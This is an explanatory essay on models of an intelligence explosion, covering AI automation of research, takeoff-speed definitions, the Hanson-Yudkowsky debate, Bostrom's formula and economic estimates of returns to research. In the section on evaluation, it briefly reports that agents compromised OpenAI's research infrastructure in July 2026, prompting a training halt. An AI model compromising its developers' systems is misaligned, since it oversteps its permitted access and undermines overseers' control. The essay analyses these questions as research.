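# Human researchers and organisations in models of an intelligence explosion

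## What is an intelligence explosion, and where do people come in?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that help to build better AI systems. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

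In Good's argument, people's only task is to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and machines design all the later ones. The argument does not cover how long each round of design takes or what a machine needs besides intelligence, such as chips, electricity and time for experiments. It also omits the period in which machines do some of the research and people do the rest, which AI companies are in now.

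More recent definitions include speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. AI can help to improve hardware (the quantity and quality of chips) or software (algorithms, data, code and training methods). Better hardware usually takes years because it depends on building factories and data centres, while a software improvement can be used in the next round of research almost at once. The paper therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, which needs no advance in hardware.

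The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, notes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that the term often means full automation, with no human intervention needed. In a broader sense, it covers any process in which AI systems contribute to better AI systems, which then contribute more. The broader sense is the useful one while people still share the work. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the meaning of "self" is disputed.

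### How companies make a frontier model, and who does the work

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of making one into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and training, analysing the results, and communicating them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same six phases to sort the work of its own AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors.

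In AISI's general description, agents currently write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In practice, the division of labour is more uneven from step to step.

People first choose a direction by deciding which abilities the next model should have, which lines of research to continue, and how to divide chips and staff among them. At OpenAI, agents did more work in every phase in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced.

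Then somebody has to propose ideas, such as a change to the training method or a new source of data. Agents do this in some projects, and the evidence on the quality of their ideas is mixed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one devised by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had never seen the recent paper that described it. Their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is an early result from one technique. Chan and colleagues, however, cite evidence that AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, and that in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work.

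AI systems have advanced furthest in writing code. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, they wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The company also reports that AI systems completed 1 per cent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. Because these figures are much lower, the share of code that AI systems write is a poor guide to how much of the research they do.

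Researchers test ideas in experiments, and the company puts those that work into a main training run, which can last three months or more. Agents now do much of the routine work at this stage. They launch experiments, watch for faults and repair the infrastructure. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Agents' performance still varies widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures from OpenAI in November showing that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

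The company also has to evaluate the model by testing what it can do and whether it behaves safely. OpenAI uses agents for some of this work, while people judge the results and decide whether to release the model. They can also stop training. After OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

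People often intervene even in the tasks they hand over to agents. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. Agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help by the time of the November figures. None of these numbers measures how much faster research as a whole has become, which is harder to determine.

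Epoch AI cautions that an intelligence explosion could begin well before AI systems do every task on its list, because they would already be helping researchers a great deal. It also cautions that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research, in which case a list of what people do now would miss them.

### Compute and algorithms

All this work serves to make models more capable, and a model's ability depends heavily on two quantities. One is compute, the computing power that goes into training. The other is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute the training needs to reach a given level of ability. Their product is effective compute:

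effective compute = A × C

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. If a company doubles the compute in its training run and also finds methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. Treating the two factors as interchangeable is a simplification, but it lets a forecaster measure progress in hardware and algorithms on one scale. In a 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used effective compute to estimate how much more of it is needed to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that could do a fifth of them.

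Researchers work mainly on A. The size of C depends on how many chips a company can buy, house and power, and therefore on investors, chip makers and builders. Progress on A also depends on C, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Their experiments use the same stock of chips as the training runs and the agents.

Better software therefore makes the next model more capable, and where it also makes models need less compute to run, a company can run more agents on the chips it already has. The case for an explosion rests largely on how big that second effect could be. Chan and colleagues consider AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They calculate that the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people.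 Progress might not speed up in proportion to the workforce, and the paper lists several frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is, loosely, how quickly AI goes from about human ability at research to far beyond it, though writers often measure fast and slow takeoffs between different points. The research project AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for saying one has happened are generally ambiguous. It also sets out the scale in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

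Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones using economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought a slow takeoff more likely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first, and it will already transform the economy.

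"Slow" is relative here. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth, while doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple case to show how abrupt this could be. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at slightly over 1, the total in successive years is about 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400.

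The first one-year doubling is the step from 200 to 400. Output grew from 101 to 200 over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI output rose from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was a third of human output. Total output would have grown by only about a third, plus ordinary growth, over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. On these assumptions, the dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

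Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy instead measures the time from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. Both points depend on what AI could do, whether or not anyone is using it for those tasks yet.

Under a test based on AI research ability, the explosion might instead start when AI systems triple the research output of a company's staff, and end when they outperform the best human scientists at every part of the job. Chan and colleagues' definition is of this general kind, since it concerns the pace of AI progress. At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

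These tests can classify the same events in opposite ways. Suppose that a company's AI systems go from useful assistants to far better than any human researcher in six months, but factories, hospitals and regulators then need ten years to make full use of them. This is a fast takeoff by the research test, but it may well be a slow one by Christiano's, since output could double over four years before growth speeds up further. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

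The measured length of a takeoff also depends on where the count starts. Chan and colleagues think that AI systems may well automate AI research before most other work. If so, AI will be able to do 20 per cent of AI research before it can do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, and the same takeoff will be longer when counted from the first point. Readers therefore need to know both the start and end points to interpret a forecast of "three years".

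The choice of test also affects which people matter. World output depends on everyone who buys, regulates or works alongside AI, but under a test of research ability, these people matter only to the extent that they affect what happens inside the laboratories.

### Where people enter a model

A mathematical model of AI progress needs a rule for how fast A rises and an assumption about compute. People can appear in the model in three places.

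People can enter these models as research labour, meaning the thinking work in research, whether done by people or AI systems. Some models add the two kinds together, so a few thousand people are negligible next to a million AI researchers. Others reserve certain tasks for people, so the number of people still matters. Human labour plainly matters now. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers as there are today.

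People also enter as organisations, which coordinate research labour and choose what it works on. A company divides its chips among training, experiments and agents. It picks the ideas that go into the main training run and can call a halt, as OpenAI did in July. A modeller might represent this as a delay, or as the fraction of available effort that turns into progress. The simplest models leave it out, which amounts to assuming that coordination and choice take no time or effort, or stay as good as they are now.

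Finally, institutions outside the company supply money, chips, customers and rules. Frontier AI companies are now spending more, as a share of US national output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined, and they depend on investors and customers for much of that money. Governments can require a company to report how far it has automated its research, or restrict what it does next. In a model, these institutions mostly affect C and the compute for experiments, so a modeller who holds the stock of chips fixed is making an assumption about them.

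Does the predicted speed of an intelligence explosion depend on how a model represents people in these three roles?

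## Is it a machine or a society that improves itself?

If an intelligence explosion comes from one AI system redesigning itself, the people around it matter only until it can manage without them. Any one system, however capable, plays a small part if progress comes instead from a whole economy of researchers, firms and tools. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these possibilities on their shared blog in late 2008, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

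Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a rise in ability that is both fast and local. Yudkowsky had in mind a single system getting far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. According to a summary in the book, Hanson put the chance of one hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. They disagreed mainly about whether the rise would be local, since Hanson also expected rapid change. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) cites Hanson's forecast that the world economy would come to double every month to every year.

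### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. His team would use each set of tools to make the next, and people would train to work closely with the machines. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding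 in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Their ideas spread throughout the computer industry, but the team never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much.

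Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but for different reasons. Word processing makes it easier to move text around, but most of the work of writing happens in the writer's brain, which the software cannot improve. If Engelbart overestimated the mechanical share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. The team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a group produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up its own progress by only 0.5 per cent.

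Yudkowsky described the loop using k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. He used it to mean the further improvement that each improvement makes possible. When k is below 1, the gains die away. In one of his examples, a 50 per cent boost to productivity leads to another 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, for a total of about 67 per cent, which is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains. When k is above 1, the gains keep growing, and a small excess can be enough for rapid growth. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

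Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, so it does not show which is right. It is good evidence about tools that leave the hardest thinking to people. AI agents do more of the work than a mouse did, though people are still closely involved in most of it.

### Yudkowsky's machine and Hanson's economy

Yudkowsky thinks the important fact about human history is that the brain stayed roughly the same throughout it. People invented farming, writing and science, and each invention made others easier, but nobody could use them to redesign the brain that did the inventing. An AI system could redesign the parts of itself that it uses to do research. For example, if it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could install the new method and use it in its next round of research.

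Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year receives the same sum every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. The first case is y = mt and the second is dy/dt = my, where y is the total return, t is time and m is the rate. He used these equations to show why past trends might be a poor guide once the output of research changes the researcher, though he did not think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI.

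Yudkowsky also thought such a loop would either stall or run away. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, might make itself 50 per cent faster by optimising its own code. It could do so only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements. A more capable system would find improvements that led to others. An outcome between these two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

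The bond analogy makes a middle course look less unlikely than Yudkowsky suggested, because compound interest neither stalls nor reaches infinity in finite time. It can be slow or fast depending on the rate, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument that the rate would be high by human standards, and he found one in evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and its prefrontal cortex about six times as large, yet the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees is enormous. Natural selection produced that gap without needing vastly more time for each step, so returns to better brain design did not collapse on the way to the human level.

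Hanson was not persuaded. Even if evolution left large flaws in the brain, he argued, spotting them would not tell anyone how to build a brain, just as seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell anyone how to build a car. He also distrusted growth models with only two factors, each of which speeds up the other, because they easily produce infinite growth. Real economies contain dozens of factors, some of which slow the rest, and they usually grow exponentially.

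Hanson preferred to start from the three occasions on which growth rose suddenly and stayed higher: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Many other factors had no such effect. He thought the three increases mainly reflected better ways of sharing innovations, and that each spread its gains more evenly than the last. He also compared a mind to a city. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody could design a vastly better city from one deep theory, because a city works by getting a great many details right. He thought the same was true of minds, and that an AI system's abilities would depend more on its stock of knowledge and computing resources than on a brilliant new architecture.

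Three cases are thin evidence, and Hanson himself called them a weak guide. They do, however, draw attention to a measurable factor, the speed at which an improvement spreads beyond its origin. Yudkowsky gave two examples in 2013. China grew faster than Australia because it could import existing knowledge. Early humans pulled further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not cross to the other species. A local explosion is therefore more likely if there are few leading projects, if they keep their methods secret, and if their systems are too different to exchange improvements. It is less likely if AI systems are alike and their owners earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves.

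Yudkowsky still expected a local explosion, mostly because he thought the returns would be so large that even a short lead would be decisive. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and this moved him towards thinking that an explosion spread over many systems was "not completely unthinkable".

The AI companies of 2026 have large staffs, buy their chips from others and depend on enormous investment, unlike the small project in a basement that Hanson took his opponent to be describing. This supports Hanson's view of what it takes to build advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if one company's agents could take over the research, because that company would by then have both the resources and AI that could improve itself.

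### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the argument into a form that leaves room for both sides. As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, restates it:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world, including the makers of its chips and the researchers whose papers the project uses.

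Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. He expected a promising project to attract more effort before that point, and the system to supply more and more of the effort afterwards. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, he therefore thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not exclude a slow one.

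A simple case shows what crossover does to the part people play. Let I be the system's intelligence, measured by the research effort it can supply, and let c be a constant amount of effort from everyone else. Recalcitrance, R, is also constant. It is then a length of time: one unit of effort, kept up for a time R, raises I by one unit. This gives:

dI/dt = (c + I)/R

I(t) = (I₀ + c)e^(t/R) − c

Suppose the system starts with one unit (I₀ = 1) and people supply ten (c = 10). Crossover comes when I reaches 10, which takes R × ln(20/11), or about 0.6R. If R is two years, that is about 14 months.

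| Time | System's effort (I) | People's share of all effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 91% |
| 0.6R | 10 | 50% |
| R | 20 | 33% |
| 2R | 71 | 12% |
| 3R | 211 | 5% |

Early progress depends mostly on people. If they all left at the start, the system would need 2.3R to reach ten units instead of 0.6R, but if they left at crossover, the delay in reaching any later level would never exceed about 0.7R. With twice as many people at the start, the system would reach any given level sooner, but crossover would come at twenty units instead of ten.

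Constant recalcitrance does not by itself produce an explosion. Long after crossover, the system in this example grows by the same percentage each period, and whether it makes years of progress in months depends on how short R is.

Now suppose that improvement gets harder, with recalcitrance starting at R₀ and rising in proportion to I. Crossover then takes about 3R₀, and progress slows throughout, from 11 units of I per R₀ at the start to 2 at crossover and eventually to barely more than 1. There is no explosion, even though the machine does most of the work after crossover. People also stay useful for longer. Going from 10 units to 100 takes about 73R₀ with their help and 90R₀ without it.

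Growth in outside effort can delay or prevent crossover. With recalcitrance again constant and R at two years, crossover never comes if outside effort doubles every eight months, because the system's own contribution cannot catch up. This is close to Hanson's view of a single project in a large and growing economy. A reader commenting on the *Superintelligence 6* guide argued similarly that effort on particular projects rises all the time, but would have to rise far more for one project to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs, and that Bostrom gave no numbers to show AI would get that far.

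When I stands for one AI system, the outside effort c can include other companies' AI systems as well as people. To find when people stop setting the pace, one should instead let I stand for all AI systems together and c for people alone. This second kind of crossover could come while no single system was ahead of the others, so Hanson could be right about the economy even if people no longer set its pace. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2013. AI systems might trade improvements freely with one another, but people cannot easily install a new algorithm in their brains, so they could be left out of a takeoff that was spread across the whole world.

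Because the formula simply adds human and machine effort together, it leaves out any task that only people can do.

### Does the society have to be human?

Other critics deny that an isolated mind could do what Yudkowsky describes. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and that a person who grew up without them would achieve very little. He wrote that no individual has ever designed something more intelligent than a human being, and that if this happens it will be the accumulated work of a civilisation. He added that science already improves its own methods and tools, yet its progress has been roughly steady while the effort put into it has grown enormously.

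In *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding similarly argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, much of it belongs to a worldwide network of specialised people and machines. A system that outgrew civilisation by itself would have to replace that network, which would be much harder than surpassing one brain.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, without any upgrade to the individual brain. In their account, primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language allowed each generation to build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored the results in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come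 from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents in shifting combinations.

They also report a kind of society inside single models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On hard problems, these steps often read as an argument between several points of view. Accuracy rose when the researchers strengthened this pattern, which suggests that the argument helps the models reach correct answers. In other work they cite, models came to argue this way more during training that rewarded only correct answers.

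If all this is right, it counts heavily against a lone machine that starts from nothing, but it does not show that AI must go on depending on human society. Evans and colleagues point out that language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication. An AI system that has absorbed that record does not need people to write it again, so although it has relied on human culture, it may already have most of what it needs from it. And if the benefit comes from argument and a division of labour, a society of AI systems might supply both. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and combine the results. Their evidence from inside single models also concerns discussions that involve no people.

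Copies of an AI system could cooperate better than people do. Yudkowsky cited as evidence a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against a team of volunteers on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its members could have individually, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. People have to pass on what they know by talking and teaching, whereas one AI system's skills can be copied to another. The game is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky noted, because Kasparov was reading his opponents' discussion forum. Yudkowsky also allowed that science may gain little from extra researchers because its discoveries have to come in sequence, in which case extra copies of an AI system would not help much either.

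Copies are likely to share the same blind spots. Evans and colleagues attribute good reasoning to distinct perspectives, and they say that today's reasoning models produce a single conversation without the hierarchy and specialisation of an effective group, which they regard as a problem for designers to work on. Nobody has yet shown that a population of copies can sustain a research field for years as a human community does.

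The strongest case for continued dependence on people is that they control resources AI would need, which has little to do with the nature of intelligence. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky remarked that a software group must still get its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company, and cannot improve what it does not control. Similarly, a million AI researchers in a data centre could discuss their work entirely among themselves and still need people to build, fund and permit the next data centre.

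### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he questions the claim that growth in its general intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt that the growth would last that long.

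Good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. He calls this a feature of "problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. The slowest part of a process also limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits too. Large increases in computing power have also produced much smaller increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

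The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that one comparison from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the relationship would hold through many rounds of improvement.

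He criticises Bostrom's formula itself. Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance (R) falls as intelligence (I) rises, so that R = 1/I. If the system's effort grows in proportion to I, the rate of improvement grows with the square of I, and intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

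Bostrom justified this by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort spent on them stayed about the same, which would require recalcitrance to be falling. But as Thorstad points out, the effort behind better chips rose steeply. Recalcitrance would have been constant if effort had kept pace with capacity, and rising if effort had grown faster. This seems a decisive reply to Bostrom's use of the historical trend, though it leaves open how recalcitrance behaves in software.

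The best answer to Thorstad starts from a weaker claim, that years of AI progress could be packed into months. This does not require growth towards infinity or a machine as far above people as people are above mice. Such an explosion could run for a few years and then meet every limit on his list. He accepts that research can speed up in its early stages, and that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten progress a short way beyond present knowledge. His own example of a bottleneck also allows a tenfold speed-up, which would turn ten years of progress into one.

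His argument from performance also depends on the choice of scale. One of his examples is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. On the Elo scale, however, each extra 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Intelligence has no natural unit, and an explosion depends on how much more research a better system can do.

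Discoveries do not automatically expand a human research workforce, but they might expand an AI workforce, because better software can make each AI researcher more capable and cheaper to run. Progress can then accelerate even as each discovery makes the next one harder, provided that research effort grows fast enough to more than compensate. Thorstad shows that ideas get harder to find and that a defender of the explosion cannot assume effort will grow fast enough. He does not rule it out, because his argument does not establish how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI research compared with how quickly an AI workforce could grow.

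## How much research effort does progress in computing take?

Economists have an equation that relates the two rates Thorstad's objection leaves open. They have fitted it to data on farming, drug development, computer chips and software. Most of its implications for an intelligence explosion depend on one number, r, the returns to research effort.

### The innovation equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation's general form in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI:

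dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is research labour. The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

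The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives that percentage, the growth rate g:

g = L^λ ÷ A^β

Growth stays steady only if L^λ and A^β rise at the same rate. The ratio r = λ/β determines how much the technology improves for a given increase in research effort. If research effort doubles and stays doubled, the technology eventually becomes 2^r times as good as it would otherwise have been. That is two extra doublings if r is 2, or a 41 per cent improvement if r is 0.5.

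### Human and automated research

Suppose that people do all the research and that their number grows at a rate n. L^λ then grows at λn and A^β at βg. Progress settles at the rate that makes these equal:

λn = βg, so g = r·n

If r is 1.5 and the workforce grows by 10 per cent a year, the technology improves by about 15 per cent a year. If workforce growth slows to 4 per cent, progress eventually slows to about 6 per cent. A field with twice as many researchers gets ahead and stays ahead, but in the long run it improves no faster unless its workforce also grows faster. If the workforce stops growing, the technology still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

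Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour then grows in proportion to A, so that L = kA for some constant k. If software improvements halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. If the improvements go into training instead, the company gets more capable AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth a proportional increase in their number. Putting kA in place of L gives:

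g = c · A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

When λ is larger than β, growth rises as A rises, so progress speeds up. When β is larger, progress slows down.

| | People do the research | AI systems do all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research labour | n, set by hiring and training | The same as the growth of A |
| Growth of A | Settles at r·n | c · A^(λ−β) |
| If r is above 1 | Steady, and faster than the workforce grows | Accelerates |
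| If r is 1 | Steady, at the same rate as the workforce | Steady |
| If r is below 1 | Steady, and slower than the workforce grows | Slows down |

With human researchers, a slightly higher r means slightly faster progress. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is even slightly above 1 and slows if r is slightly below 1. A different equation applies if people keep even a few of the tasks. Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find amounts to saying that β is above 0, but β would have to be larger than λ to prevent acceleration.

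### Estimates from chips and software

Steady progress equals r·n, so one can estimate r by dividing a technology's past growth by the past growth of the research effort behind it.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known case. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared chip density with the number of researchers working to raise it. By the end of their data, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had therefore doubled a little over four times in roughly four decades, while chip density had doubled about 20 times. On this rough calculation, density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was about 5.

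Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry, product and firm they examined, and chips are one of their clearest examples. Even so, an r of 5 for chips is far above the threshold for acceleration. Chips improved at a steady rate because the number of chip designers did not grow in step with the number of transistors. The figure also overstates what adding researchers alone would achieve, since Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases.

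A software intelligence explosion would depend on progress in algorithms, for which the record is patchier. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware, and came fairly smoothly, mostly through small improvements. Estimating r from these gains would also require a matching record of the research effort in each field.

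Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared ways of estimating both exponents in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Computer chess is relatively easy because programs have had ratings for many years, so researchers can compare changes in progress with changes in effort. In many other fields, researchers have only an average rate of improvement, which fits many combinations of λ and β. For these fields, they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of plausible values, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and produces a probability distribution. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this work implies that software progress would not accelerate with a research team of fixed size. Acceleration would require better software to add to the research workforce.

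In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and progress by existing estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both included values at which automated research would slow down.

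Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight in total research effort, based on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, with some adjustments. With that weighting, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.96. In a similar calculation, Cunningham and colleagues had efficiency and effort both tripling each year, which gives an r of 1. The two results are not independent, since they draw on similar data about the same few companies.

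Both calculations count compute as part of research effort, but a software intelligence explosion would have to work with a roughly fixed stock of chips. On one simple assumption about how labour and compute combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that this constraint would cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1.

An r of about 1 also means that the present pace depends on research effort growing very fast. If effort grew by 10 per cent a year instead of tripling, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow by only 10 per cent a year. If effort stopped growing and β were 1, the growth rate would halve in about 11 months, the time A would take to double. So while people do the research, companies can keep up the pace only by continuing to hire quickly and buy more chips.

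### The 17-month example

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

The starting pace comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many AI tests on a single scale so that models can be compared even if they have no tests in common. On that evidence, software improvements alone double the efficiency of training compute about every 4.5 months.

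Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, which is about 8.5. Nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

If r is instead 0.8 and λ stays at 1.40, β is 1.75 and λ − β is −0.35. Each doubling then reduces the growth rate to about 78 per cent of its previous value, so the next doubling takes 27 per cent longer.

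| Doublings of A | Months taken (r = 1.39) | Pace reached | Months taken (r = 0.8) | Pace reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3× | 4.5 | 0.8× |
| 3 | 11 | 2.3× | 18 | 0.5× |
| 5 | 14 | 3.9× | 39 | 0.3× |
| 7 | 16 | 6.6× | 73 | 0.2× |
| 9 | 17 | 11× | 129 | 0.1× |

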